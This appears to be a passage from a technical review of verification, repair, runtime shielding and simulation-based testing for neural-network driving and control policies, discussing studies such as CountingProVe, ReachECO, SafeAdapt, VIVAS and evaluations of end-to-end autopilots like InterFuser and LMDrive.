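On the curvature policy, the violations are spread evenly between 0.6 and 1, so their median is 0.8. If CountingProVe cuts at the median and keeps [0.8, 1], every input in that piece fails, and the piece is a fifth of the original set. The cut left about half the violations on the other side, so the estimate is doubled to 2 × 1 × 0.2 = 40 per cent. If it keeps [0, 0.8], a quarter of the inputs fail, and the estimate is again 2 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 40 per cent.

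A sample rarely gives the exact median. With a cut at 0.78, the two possible estimates are 44 and 36 per cent, but their average is still 40. The average is the same wherever the cut falls, so a poor choice makes the estimates more variable without biasing them.

CountingProVe divides each estimate by 2^*β*, where *β* is a tolerance set by the user, and reports the lowest result from *t* independent repetitions. Each estimate is correct on average, so it exceeds 2^*β* times the true value with a probability of at most 2^(−*β*). The reported figure is too high only if all *t* estimates exceed that limit, which has a probability of at most 2^(−*βt*). With *β* = 0.1 and *t* = 100, the figure is a correct lower bound with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent. A lower bound on the violating share can only show that a policy is bad. Running the same procedure on the opposite query gives a lower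 bound on the obedient share, and so an upper bound on the violating share.

Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) report in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that CountingProVe struggles when the violating share is about 1 per cent or less. They also used a formal verifier in those cases, which are the ones where driving most needs CountingProVe.

A percentage also does not show where the violations are. Several methods therefore approximate the preimage, which is the set of all inputs that lead to a given kind of output:

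- *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* introduces ε-ProVe, which returns areas of the input set with a probabilistic guarantee about their contents.
- *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) uses randomized methods to describe the regions compactly, since people can interpret a few large regions more easily than thousands of small boxes.
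- Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, extend an earlier tool, PREMAP, to the convolutional networks common in image processing. Their version can estimate how often a network gives the right output when stickers or lighting obscure part of an image.

An approximate failure region can include harmless states or leave out failures, and its purpose determines which error matters more. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) searches for states in which a network trained to certify safety violates the certificate's conditions. Its regions can safely include harmless states because the software checks each sampled state exactly before using it. Leaving out violations is worse because they then go uncorrected.

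Another way to reduce the computation is to describe the images with fewer numbers. SEVIN (Parameshwaran et al., 2025), a verification method for image-based controllers, trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. An engineer can then map regions in terms of those numbers instead of pixels. But the map cannot show failures on images that the autoencoder can't produce from any combination of those numbers.

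### A small region can go unnoticed in tests

Corsi and colleagues compared violation rates with ordinary testing. They began with a simple grid world in which an agent must reach a target without ever moving towards an adjacent obstacle. They tested 25 trained agents for about 120,000 actions each, and none collided.

A verifier found violations in all of the agents. The average share of violating inputs ranged from 0.05 to 0.09 per cent, depending on the random seed used in training. When Corsi and colleagues started the agents close to the violating inputs, 1.1 to 2.1 per cent of runs ended in a collision.

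Marzari and colleagues suggest that the violation rate can serve as the probability of an unsafe action, which is correct if all inputs in the set are equally likely. In the grid world, the agents evidently encountered violating inputs much less often than this assumes. If their 120,000 actions had been a uniform sample of the inputs that the property covers, a rate of 0.05 per cent would have produced about 60 violations, but there were none. For a car, the violation rate could be too low as well as too high, because a region that covers a tiny part of the input set might include a common situation, such as waiting at a junction in low sun.

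Corsi and colleagues repeated the comparison with agents that control a TurtleBot 4 robot and take 15 laser distances as their main input. The agents collided in 1 to 2 per cent of ordinary runs and in 17 to 23 per cent of runs that began near their own violating inputs. When four of the agents started near the violating inputs of a fifth, they collided in only 1 to 3 per cent of runs. So a map of one agent's failures may be of little use for another, even if both learned the same task in the same way.

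They also drew heat maps of the grid world showing the violation rate in each cell. Agents that had performed equally well had quite different maps, and a single agent's map changed during training. In one corner cell, the rate fell by about two thirds over 20 training updates, dropped to zero over the next 20, and then rose again.

### The parking study

A study of automated parking shows why it is important to check which inputs an answer covers. *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-Based Agent for Automated Car Parking* (Bellotti, Berta and colleagues, 2025) applied Marabou to a policy that parks a simulated Audi e-tron in CARLA and succeeds in 96 per cent of attempts. Five times a second, the policy receives 61 laser distances from each of the last five frames and some signals from the car, then chooses the throttle, brake, steering and gear direction.

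They took one moment from each of three successful parking attempts. For each moment they defined two ranges of commands that could cause a collision. The throttle runs up to 1, "hard" steering means at least 75 per cent of the maximum angle, and the brake is off in every case.

| Situation | Forbidden commands |
|---|---|
| Cars on both sides of the parking space | forwards, throttle at least 0.9, hard left; or the same, hard right |
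| Car behind | reverse, throttle 0.05 to 0.5; or reverse, throttle at least 0.75 |
| Two cars on the left | forwards, throttle at least 0.25, hard left; or reverse, throttle at least 0.25, hard right |

Without noise, all six queries were UNSAT. Bellotti and colleagues then added random noise to the laser distances and ran 1,000 trials for each test. For the command to accelerate hard to the left between two parked cars, 11 per cent of the trials with Gaussian noise were SAT.

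Bellotti and colleagues do not state explicitly which inputs each query allowed. Every query seems to have fixed them to a single point, because the three situations are recorded data points and the paper leaves ranges of inputs to future work. If so, Marabou had nothing to search, and running the network once on each input would give the same answers. The six UNSAT answers would then cover only three inputs, with no guarantee for a car parked a centimetre further away.

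On this reading, the results with noise are statistical estimates, not proofs about a region. The 11 per cent figure has a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. Even if none of the 1,000 trials had been SAT, the true rate could still have been as high as 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A single query that let every distance vary by up to, say, 5 centimetres would test the whole region around the recorded point. With 305 distances varying, the answer might well be "unknown", and the query could not cover all Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit.

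The forbidden ranges leave gaps too. Reversing towards the car behind with a throttle of 0.6 would break neither rule for that situation.

As the noise got stronger, the share of SAT answers usually rose at first, then fell because the car stood still more often. Bellotti and colleagues consider this useful, since a stationary car could hand control back to the driver. They argue that the policy learned from heavy collision penalties to move only when it was safe. But strong Gaussian noise pushes the inputs beyond the range used in training, so a simpler explanation may be that the network just happens to keep the car still on inputs it was never trained on. Under another type of noise, which stayed within the range, the share of stationary cases levelled off at about half. Either way, a stationary car breaks none of the six rules, just as a network that always brakes would have satisfied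 the highway property.

### Regions in terms of the scenario

An engineer can do little with a failure region defined by 305 laser distances. It would be more useful to know that the car fails when a slow vehicle cuts in from less than a certain distance, which requires mapping failures by scenario settings such as speeds, distances and weather. Fog strength in the lane-keeping study is such a setting, but the verifier could handle it directly only because each image was a simple blend of two others. In most scenarios, a simulator connects the settings to the outcome, and no network verifier can analyze the simulator.

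Li, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning*, get round this by training a small ReLU network to imitate the simulator's results. They tested LAV, then one of the best-performing driving systems on the CARLA leaderboard, in five traffic scenarios with two versions of each. The settings included the other road user's speed, the distance at which it began to act, and eight aspects of the weather. The method has four steps:

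1. Run many simulated drives with different settings, and record the smallest distance between the car and the other road user in each.
2. Train the small network, known as a surrogate, to predict this distance from the settings.
3. Find the surrogate's largest error, *λ*, on a random sample of drives.
4. Use a verifier to check whether the surrogate's prediction minus *λ* is at least 0.1 metres for every combination of settings.

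If the check succeeds, with 99.9 per cent confidence the real system keeps its distance in at least 99 per cent of cases. This guarantee requires about 1,600 sampled drives. The verifier's proof covers every setting of the surrogate, but the conclusion about the real system is only probabilistic because the surrogate was compared with it only on samples.

Three of the ten cases passed: one of the two emergency-braking cases and both pedestrian-following cases. A failed check does not always mean that the car is unsafe. In the other emergency-braking case, the surrogate's lowest prediction was a comfortable 5.5 metres, but its error could reach 6.9 metres, so the result is closer to "unknown" than to SAT. In other cases the surrogate predicted distances as low as −5.8 metres, which is impossible for an ordinary distance. An engineer would have to run these settings in the simulator to find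 out whether the car crashes.

For cases that failed, Li and colleagues chose two settings at a time, divided their ranges into a 20 × 20 grid and used a solver to compute how far the surrogate's prediction could fall below 0.1 metres in each cell. The solver considers every value of the remaining settings, so the surrogate predicts no violation in a safe cell, whatever the weather. When a car cut in from behind an obstacle, cells were safer if that car was fast and started far away. No cell was safe on the grid for the two distance settings, so distance alone could not make up for an unfavourable speed.

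These grids show where the surrogate fails, which may differ from where the car fails. The calculation for each cell leaves out *λ*, which was 0.4 metres in this case, so a cell counts as safe if the surrogate predicts a distance of 0.2 metres, even though the real distance could be zero. The solver would have to subtract *λ* in this calculation too for the cells counted as safe to have even the probabilistic guarantee.

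The surrogate also helped expose a fault in LAV. The surrogate's error was suspiciously large in two scenarios, and the simulation records showed that the car sometimes stopped in the middle of the road for no apparent reason. This happened in 1 of 3,000 drives in one scenario and 26 of 3,000 in the other. Li and colleagues removed these drives and retrained the surrogates, so the guarantees don't cover the sudden stops. The stops also conflict with the method's assumption that the settings fully determine what happens in a drive.

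If the policy and its surroundings are simple enough, a solver can analyze the scenario settings directly, without a surrogate. *Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues) does this for a drone that flies over a grid. The drone follows fixed rules instead of a learned policy. It heads for its destination, climbs when an obstacle is in the way and sidesteps no-fly zones. The settings are the positions and sizes of up to four obstacles and four no-fly zones, 36 numbers in all. An SMT solver searches for a placement that makes the mission fail. A SAT answer includes the placement and the failed flight. An UNSAT answer means that no placement in the given ranges makes the mission fail within a fixed number of steps.

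On the largest grid Ul Ain and colleagues used, all 2,285 completed queries were UNSAT when the obstacles and zones had to be small and away from the drone's usual route. All 2,379 queries were SAT when they could be larger and near the route. The slowest took 16 seconds. But the team chose both groups of ranges in advance and labelled them "safe" and "risky", so the results confirmed the labels but did not locate the boundary. The near edge of each obstacle is at least 25 cells up the grid's *y*-axis in the safe group and at most 10 in the risky group, and the queries did not cover placements in between. Bisection could narrow that gap, but it would also need the opposite query, which asks whether any placement lets the mission succeed, because SAT in the risky group shows only that at least one placement there makes it fail.

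## What happens to earlier proofs when the policy is repaired?

An engineer who finds a failure region will usually want to retrain the policy on it, but an UNSAT answer applies only to the network the verifier checked. If a policy passes its queries on straight roads and fails on turns, retraining it for turns changes the weights, so the straight-road proofs don't cover the new network. The old properties may still hold, but the engineer can't be sure without checking them again.

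### How fixing sharp bends can spoil gentle ones

The curvature policy *y* = ReLU(2*k*) − ReLU(3*k* − 1.5) understeers by 0.3 or more when *k* is at least 0.6. It never oversteers, so a search for violations of the rule that *y* must stay below 2*k* + 0.1 returns UNSAT on all of [0, 1]. If training on sharp bends raises the steering unit's weight from 2 to 3.3, the policy satisfies the understeer rule everywhere. But on gentle bends it outputs 3.3*k* where the road needs 2*k*, and it breaks the oversteer rule from about *k* = 0.08 to *k* = 0.82.

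Removing the cutback unit would also fix the sharp bends, and the policy would still output exactly 2*k* on [0, 0.5]. Every open-loop proof for that range would remain valid, because these proofs depend only on the outputs over their input sets. A closed-loop proof remains valid if the outputs stay the same at every state in its reachable sets. Ordinary retraining rarely leaves outputs unchanged, since each weight affects the response to many inputs.

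### Redoing the proof with less work

The simplest remedy is to keep every old query and run it again after each change. IVAN, a tool presented in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023), makes these reruns faster. A branch-and-bound proof produces a tree of splits. IVAN removes the splits that did little to improve the bounds and starts the new proof from the remaining tree. In a small worked example, this reduces the bound calculations from nine to three. In the paper's tests, the average speedup was 2.4 times for image classifiers and 3.8 times for the ACAS Xu networks.

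A split can be reused on a new network because it only determines how to divide the problem, and the tool recalculates the bounds on every piece. The contradictions that Elsaleh and colleagues record depend on the old weights, so their method requires the network to stay fixed. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) adapts Marabou to changed weights and reports savings in most cases where the change is small, but retraining for a new driving stage may well be a large change.

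### Changing only the states that fail

In closed-loop driving, correcting the last command before a crash often won't prevent it. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, use the failed reachability calculation to find the point where a different command would have helped. Their method, ReachECO, applies to policies that divide the possible states into a finite number of box-shaped cells and give one command per cell. These policies learn by gradient descent, as usual, but become logic circuits instead of ReLU networks.

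The repair works as follows:

1. The verifier computes the reachable set one decision at a time until part of it might enter an unsafe state.
2. ReachECO tries other commands for that part. If none avoids the danger, it goes back one decision and looks for a command that keeps the car safe for two decisions, then three, and so on.
3. When it can show that no available command helps from some states, it treats those states as unsafe from then on.
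4. A constraint solver chooses one command for each cell so that all the repairs work together, and tries to stay close to the original commands.
5. The verifier resumes from the earliest decision that the changes could affect.

Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller the method certifies is safe in the model, and that the method always finishes. If the method searches every command and the solver does not run out of time, it also finds a repair whenever the verifier's bounds can confirm one.

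They tested it on three tasks, and it certified all nine controllers:

| Task | Certified | Simulated failures before repair | Extent of the repair | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 of 5 | 12–33% of runs | about 13% of states | 19 seconds |
| Spacecraft docking | 3 of 3 | none for two controllers, 24% for the third | 0, 5 and 3,309 cells | 15–65 minutes |
| Car steering around obstacles | 1 of 1 | none in 1,000 runs | 39 cells | 42 seconds |

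The cruise-control certificates have no time limit, and none of the repaired controllers crashed in simulation. For the car that steers around obstacles, the verifier found a possible collision after three decisions before the repair, and the repair made a proof possible. Kresse and colleagues acknowledge that loose bounds may have caused the collision result, so the original policy may not have had a fault.

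Retraining the cruise controllers on the verifier's counterexamples until they passed verification changed the command in 97 per cent of states, counting even tiny differences. ReachECO changed it in 8 per cent when given the same advance information about which states make a crash unavoidable. Retraining therefore changed the command in almost every state that an earlier proof could have relied on.

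The repaired controller is identical to the original outside the changed cells. An earlier closed-loop proof therefore remains valid if its reachable sets never touch those cells. An engineer who has stored the sets can check this quickly. Otherwise, the verifier must redo the proof from the first decision at which a reachable set touches a changed cell. Kresse and colleagues did not test repairs across separate stages, but an engineer could include the starting states for both straights and turns in one repair and require the properties of both.

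The systems are small, with two to four state variables that the controller receives directly. In the cruise-control model, the car ahead never changes speed, and relative acceleration can reach 100 m/s², roughly ten times what an ordinary car can achieve. Its certificates are therefore much less relevant to real traffic than the comparison between repair methods is.

Earlier repair methods also tried to preserve what already worked. *Safe-by-Repair* (2021) corrects a single counterexample while formally preserving safety on a set of states that already passed, but it works only for a special type of network. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (2023) divides the starting states into regions and repairs the failing regions one at a time, with a penalty to protect those that already pass. A verifier then rechecks every region, and those that passed before the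 repair consistently pass after it.

### Proving a whole range of weights

An old proof can also remain valid after retraining if it covers many networks. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling, 2025) looks for the largest connected region of weights in which every network satisfies a given rule. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies this to reinforcement learning, using interval arithmetic to find a permitted range for each weight. After every training step, the software moves any weight outside its range back to the nearest end. The old rule then holds throughout the retraining and doesn't need to be verified again.

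One test of SafeAdapt used Frozen Lake, in which an agent must cross a 4 × 4 grid without falling into holes. A policy learned one layout, then was retrained on another with the holes in different places. It learned the new layout perfectly under every retraining method. On the old layout, however, only 10 per cent of runs were still safe after ordinary retraining, compared with 60 per cent after a common method that discourages changes to important weights and 100 per cent after SafeAdapt.

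The guarantee requires a complete list of the states in which some action is unsafe. This list is easy to produce for sixteen squares but impossible for a car with continuous position and speed. Anisimov and colleagues point out that the permitted ranges may also contain no policy that can do the new task.

Retraining the curvature policy within SafeAdapt's ranges could fail even though a safe solution exists. Suppose that only the cutback unit's weight, currently 3, may change. Any weight from 0 to just under 3.6 preserves both steering rules on gentle bends, but sharp bends need a weight below 1.8. SafeAdapt's ranges are symmetric around the old weight, so they could extend only from about 2.4 to 3.6, which excludes every weight that works on sharp bends.

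### Verifying in every round of training

*Trainify*, by Jin, Tian and colleagues (2022), puts the verifier inside the training loop. Like ReachECO, it divides the states into boxes. The network receives the limits of the current box instead of the exact state, so it gives the same command throughout the box. For each box, the software runs the network once and calculates which boxes the system could enter next. This produces a finite graph, and a standard program called a model checker can test every property on it. If a property fails, the software splits the boxes where it failed and trains the network again. It repeats this cycle until every property holds.

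Each round of training invalidates the previous proofs, but the next check produces new ones for every property on its list. An engineer who works in stages would therefore keep the straight-road properties on the list when adding properties for turns.

Jin and colleagues tried six classic control tasks, none of which involved driving on a road. All 16 combinations of network and property passed verification. For conventionally trained networks, Verisig 2.0 proved only 8 of the 16. It did not support the property in six of the other eight, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit of Jin and colleagues' training method. Simulations did find violations in three of the conventional cases.

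Because the software runs the network only once per box, the network's size has little effect on verification time. For a Mountain Car policy with two layers of 200 units, a check took 29 seconds on average, while Verisig 2.0 needed about an hour for a conventional policy of the same size. The number of boxes has a much larger effect, so the method, like others that divide the input set, is unsuitable for camera images.

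The loop of verification and retraining may also never end, since retraining can break a property that passed in the previous round. Kresse and colleagues note that repeated fine-tuning on counterexamples is not guaranteed to finish.

### Putting the rule into the training loss

Another approach is to train the network to obey the rule from the start, in the hope that each new proof will be easier. Differentiable logics do this by converting a logical rule into a number that training can improve. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which each statement has a degree of truth between 0 and 1. "And" takes the smaller of two values and "or" takes the larger. If "the car brakes" has the value 0.3 and "the car steers left" has 0.8, then "the car brakes or steers left" has 0.8. Training then penalizes the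 network for breaking the rule as well as for wrong predictions.

The Maynooth University team applied this to a JetBot, a small robot car that follows a road made of Lego plates. Its network had about 234,000 parameters and learned from 385 camera images to predict the coordinates of the middle of the path. The rule was that small changes to an image must not move this point by more than a set distance. During training, a gradient search looked for the change to each image that broke the rule most severely, and the penalty applied to that change.

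The network satisfied the rule much more often after this training, but Bukhari and colleagues could not prove that it always did. One verifier returned "unknown", and others stopped with errors, some because they did not support the network's layers. The team also found that alpha-beta-CROWN would need modification to suit a network that outputs coordinates instead of a class.

Another tool, NNV, did bound the point's horizontal position. For changes of at most 0.001 to the normalized image, the bounds were pixels 9 to 107 of a 112-pixel image for the ordinary network, and 8 to 107 for the one trained with the rule. At 0.01, they covered the whole image for both networks. Bukhari and colleagues take the wide bounds as evidence that the network is sensitive to small changes, but the calculation may have been too loose to show whether it is.

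The result was probably poor because the training penalized only the worst images that a search could find, which does not necessarily tighten a verifier's bounds. In the 2026 ARCH-COMP event, the robot policy trained on whole sets of inputs was much faster to verify than the ordinary one. Such training could make it faster to repeat the proofs at each stage, but it would not keep the old proofs valid.

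### Leaving the weights alone

If the engineer leaves the weights unchanged, every UNSAT answer still holds for the network. The failure regions also remain, so something else must keep the car safe there. A shield can replace the network's unsafe commands, as in traffic, but checking every decision can be slow. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) therefore switch the shield on only where they have not proved the network safe.

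They prepare the regions before the robot moves:

1. ε-ProVe, the sampling tool mentioned in the previous section, divides the input set into regions. If it finds no violation among its samples from a region, it labels the region safe. Otherwise it either splits the region further or labels it unsafe.
2. Marabou checks every region with a "safe" label. If the answer is SAT, the label changes to "unsafe".
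3. A clustering program merges the unsafe regions, which numbered about 60,000 on average in one task, into a smaller number of larger ones. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, so the shield may run when it isn't needed, but they leave out no unsafe region.
4. A solver can turn the merged regions into a short logical formula, so that the robot can quickly look up whether its current input is in one.

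Corsi and colleagues left the formula out of their measurements because it was slightly slower than checking the regions directly.

The experiments covered five policies in each of two tasks. In Particle World, an agent moves around obstacles on a plane, and in Mapless Navigation, a robot finds its way through an unknown arena. The five Particle World policies had no collisions in 100 trials, but the verifier returned SAT for all of them. The slowdowns in the table are relative to running the network without a shield.

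| | Particle World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown with the shield always on | 31–40 times | 4.4–4.8 times |
| Slowdown with the shield on only in unsafe regions | 13–22 times | 1.5–3.6 times |
| Share of decisions with the shield on | 29–45% | 1–62% |
| Marabou checked the safe regions | yes | no |

Running time fell by 41 to 65 per cent in Particle World and by 20 to 71 per cent in Mapless Navigation. Corsi and colleagues skipped the formal check in Mapless Navigation to save time, so the biggest reduction has only a probabilistic guarantee. In Particle World, the check took about two hours per policy. The slowdowns depend on the shield's specification, which contained 1,000 formulas for each task.

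### What the shield still needs

The proof about the network does not show that the shield's replacement commands are safe. A separate proof has to show that the shield has a safe command available in every state where it might take over. Corsi and colleagues generate their shield automatically from a logical specification, so the shield is guaranteed to follow it. The robot's safety then depends on that specification and on the model of how the robot and its surroundings move.

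The handover from the network to the shield also needs a proof. If the verifier has shown only that the network's next command never causes a collision, the car could still enter an unproved region too fast to stop, and the shield would take over too late. An always-on shield can keep the car out of such states, but if the shield is off part of the time, the property proved for the network must rule them out. For two cars in one lane, the safe-distance condition of Prebet and colleagues would work, because it guarantees that braking at the next decision will still be enough to avoid a collision.

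A shield can also invalidate earlier closed-loop proofs, even though the network is unchanged, because those proofs assumed that the network's commands reached the car. For example, the racing-car proofs for whole tracks required the car to enter each segment at almost exactly 2.4 metres per second. A shield that braked for another car would violate that condition. The engineer would have to either show that the shield never intervenes within the old reachable sets or repeat the proof with the shield included.

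If the engineer retrains the network later, the shield can stay the same, since its specification does not depend on the network's weights. The map of safe regions does depend on the weights, so the verifier has to check those regions again before the engineer can switch off the shield in any of them.

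## What can be done for policies too large to prove?

All the proofs so far concern networks much smaller than the driving models that companies and research groups now build. LMDrive, one of the systems tested in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, plans its path with LLaVA, a language model that can also read images. LMDrive's version of LLaVA has about 7 billion parameters. NVIDIA says its open driving model Alpamayo 1, released in January 2026, has 10 billion parameters.

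| Network | Input | Approximate size | What a verifier has proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtlebot policy (Amir and colleagues) | 9 numbers | 500 parameters | single decisions and simple loops |
| Racing-car policy (Ivanov and colleagues) | 21 laser distances | up to 19,000 parameters | one turn |
| Lane-keeping policy (Ghalan and colleagues) | one camera image | up to 102,000 ReLUs | average steering along a route |
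| LMDrive | cameras, LiDAR and instructions in words | 7 billion parameters | nothing published |
| Alpamayo 1 | several cameras | 10 billion parameters | nothing published |

Alpamayo 1 has about half a million times as many parameters as the largest racing-car network with a proof.

### What stops the proof

A larger network usually has more undecided units, but size is only part of the problem. Alpha-beta-CROWN has verified an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though only on tiny sets of images.

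Some types of layer are also harder to verify than others. LLaVA and the fusion networks in two of the other autopilots, InterFuser and Transfuser, are transformers, which rely on attention, an operation that multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. Such products are harder to bound than ReLUs. If *x* lies between −1 and 1, then *x* times *x* lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic treats the two factors as unrelated and gives −1 to 1. A product also has no linear pieces, so a solver cannot handle it by checking a finite list of cases. InterFuser, Transfuser and the fourth autopilot, MILE, also use a recurrent unit, which multiplies quantities too and feeds its own output back in. Verifiers can handle some of these layers in small networks, but in the 2026 competition most tools left many queries unanswered even on the small vision transformers.

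A closed-loop proof for a camera policy would also need a formula, or at least sound bounds, for the camera image at every position of the car, in every light and with every arrangement of traffic. The racing car's sensor model needed only a few lines of geometry. No comparable model exists for a camera on a city street. CARLA can render the image, but no network verifier can analyze the renderer. The tests of the four autopilots also showed that CARLA can produce different sensor data for the same state of the world, so even the simulator does not define a single image for each situation.

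An engineer can train a smaller network that the verifier can handle, as in the lane-keeping study. The proof then covers only that network, so she still has to run the large one to learn how it behaves.

### Training a car to cause crashes

Falsification works for a network of any size. *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) trains another car to provoke violations. This adversary drives in front of several "victim" cars. It succeeds if two victims come closer together than a set safe distance while the adversary itself stays safe, so it cannot succeed by ramming them.

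A formula in temporal logic expresses this goal, and each simulated drive gets a score called its robustness, which is positive when the adversary succeeds. The score is the lower of two parts, one for the gap between the victims and one for the adversary's own safety. For example, if the safe distance is 5 metres, the first part is −2 when the victims' smallest gap is 7 metres and +1 when it is 4 metres.

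The adversary receives 346 numbers, mostly LiDAR distances, and controls its own steering and acceleration. It learns by soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm suited to continuous commands. It receives small rewards for speed and distance during each drive, and a larger one at the end that depends on success or failure.

Chang and colleagues compared it with cross-entropy search, an older method that samples the settings of a scripted manoeuvre, keeps the most dangerous ones and samples more like them. The table gives averages over four repetitions of 1,000 samples each.

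| | Platoon in one lane: cross-entropy | Platoon: trained adversary | Several lanes: cross-entropy | Several lanes: trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 528 | 104 | 118 | 155 |
| Seconds per simulation | 3.6 | 7.3 | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| Discrepancy (lower means better coverage) | 0.111 | 0.094 | 0.092 | 0.147 |
| Dispersion (lower means better coverage) | 0.954 | 0.903 | 0.852 | 0.830 |
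| Severity of the counterexamples | 0.174 | 0.113 | 0.233 | 0.402 |

On the multi-lane road, the trained adversary found about 30 per cent more counterexamples than cross-entropy search, and they were more severe. But each simulation took more than three times as long, so the adversary found one counterexample about every 47 seconds, compared with one every 19 seconds for cross-entropy search. The adversary's counterexamples were more varied on both coverage measures in the platoon, but on only one of them with several lanes. Chang and colleagues also describe its counterexamples as more realistic, based on how far its driving departed from that of an ordinary car, but the differences are small compared with the variation between repetitions.

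The victims used adaptive cruise control and a fixed rule for changing lanes, so the experiment did not test a learned driving policy. The method could be applied to one, because it requires only the simulated outcome, not the policy's weights. Even then, a thousand counterexamples may all be versions of the same crash, and no driver in the victim's place may have been able to avoid some of them.

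### Scenarios from a model checker

VIVAS, a test framework first developed for spacecraft, addresses the problem of variety by listing in advance the situations to test. In *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta applied it to highway driving in CARLA.

The first step was a symbolic model, a set of logical and arithmetic rules for three cars on a three-lane highway. The car under test stays in the middle lane and brakes for traffic. The other two may accelerate, brake and change lanes freely within physical limits, but may not cause a collision. Time advances in one-second steps.

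The model places the car under test at the centre of a 3 × 3 grid, and each of the two other cars occupies one of the eight surrounding cells. The position of the cells ahead depends on the braking distance of the car under test, so at 5 metres per second "ahead to the left" means 9.7 to 23.7 metres in front, in the left lane. A scenario is one arrangement of the two other cars followed later by another, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 scenarios.

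VIVAS turns each scenario into a test as follows:

1. It gives a model checker the claim that the scenario can never happen.
2. The model checker searches for a counterexample, which is a sequence of movements that takes the two cars from the first arrangement to the second.
3. VIVAS converts these movements into a script for the two cars in CARLA.
4. The driving system under test drives among them, using its own sensors and controller.
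5. A monitor checks the recording for two things: whether the planned scenario really occurred, and whether the car reached its goal without hitting a vehicle ahead.

A SAT answer here therefore only produces a test, which must be run before we can conclude anything about the policy. Because the monitor checks the recorded drive, an inaccurate symbolic model can lead to a wasted test but cannot cause a crash to be recorded as a pass. This matters because Goyal and colleagues consider it extremely challenging to build a symbolic model that is certain to include everything a learned component might do.

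The coverage criterion included 144 of the 4,096 scenarios. Goyal and colleagues say they chose these by removing symmetrical cases, but mirroring the road and swapping the two cars could reduce the number only to about 1,000, so they must have left out other situations too. The model checker found 142 of the scenarios within 1,000 seconds each and the other two within 1,300. The researchers then ran each scenario in four kinds of weather and from three starting positions, a total of 1,728 drives per system.

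| | InterFuser | TCP | TF++ | LAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives with a crash into a vehicle ahead | 253 | 19 | 228 | 222 |
| Drives that did not reach the goal | 229 | 1,020 | 230 | 743 |
| Drives in which the planned scenario occurred | 816 | 235 | 610 | 231 |
| Scenarios that occurred at least once, of 144 | 90 | 64 | 86 | 35 |
| Of these, scenarios with at least one crash | 32 | 1 | 24 | 5 |

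TCP's few crashes are not evidence of good driving, because it stopped whenever another car approached in the next lane and failed to reach the goal in 59 per cent of drives. LAV often changed lanes for no clear reason at the start.

In one of InterFuser's crashes, at night in heavy rain, one car moved into the lane ahead and a second cut in close behind the first. The telemetry showed 75 per cent throttle and no braking when the second car was already in InterFuser's lane, and the brakes came on only after the impact. The same scenario ended without a crash in the other three weather conditions, so a scenario can count as covered even though some versions of it remain dangerous. Bad weather was not consistently worse, as InterFuser crashed 69 times at clear noon and 62 times on the rainy night.

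Even InterFuser, which did best, encountered only 90 of the 144 planned scenarios. The driving systems varied their speed more than the symbolic model assumed, and the cars in CARLA could accelerate and brake much harder. The scripted cars did not react to the car under test. They sometimes hit each other, and they may have cut in where no driver could have braked in time. InterFuser crashed in 160 of 576 drives when they started 4 metres behind it, and in 55 when they started level with it. VIVAS does not determine how many of those crashes were avoidable.

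### Testing at the edge of caution

Critical-configuration testing, the method in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, calculates in advance whether a safe response exists. In its test cases, a car must either stop cautiously before a place where paths cross or progress and clear it in time. The researchers expected mistakes to cluster near the point where progress becomes safe.

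To find that point, they measured how quickly each autopilot brakes and accelerates. InterFuser, for example, needs about 4.8 seconds to cross a 20-metre junction from a standstill. Another car approaching at 5 metres per second, InterFuser's own top speed, covers 24 metres in that time. InterFuser should therefore wait if that car is less than 24 metres from the junction. If the car is further away, InterFuser may go, provided it also has the 2.3 metres it needs to stop behind any vehicle on the far side. For a merge, the calculation adds the arriving car's braking distance.

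At traffic lights, the calculation starts when the light turns yellow. CARLA shows yellow for 3 seconds and then red in every direction for 2. A car that does not stop must enter the junction within 3 seconds and leave it within 5.

The researchers varied the distances around these critical values and ran every case five times. The arriving car used the same autopilot, so a collision between the two cars counted against that autopilot, whichever car caused it.

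| Manoeuvre | InterFuser | MILE | Transfuser | LMDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | crashes mostly between the distances at which it waits and those at which it goes | crashes at one tested distance for each starting speed | crashes in between, and occasionally leaves the road | some crashes, and often leaves the road |
| Changing lanes | crashes at many distances up to 25 m | never changes lane | never changes lane | never changes lane |
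| Crossing at a yield sign | never waits safely | never waits safely | never waits safely | never waits safely, and often turns right instead of going straight |
| Crossing as the light turns yellow | usually clears the junction in time | usually in time, less reliably from a standstill | always stops | leaves too late, or turns right |

The best results were in merging, where all four autopilots could both wait and merge safely. The clearest failure was at the yield sign, where InterFuser drove into the junction even when another car was closer than the critical distance. This led to collisions when the other car was very near, and put both cars in the junction together when it was further away. In earlier tests, three of four conventional autopilots, which were built from separate modules, could wait safely at a yield sign.

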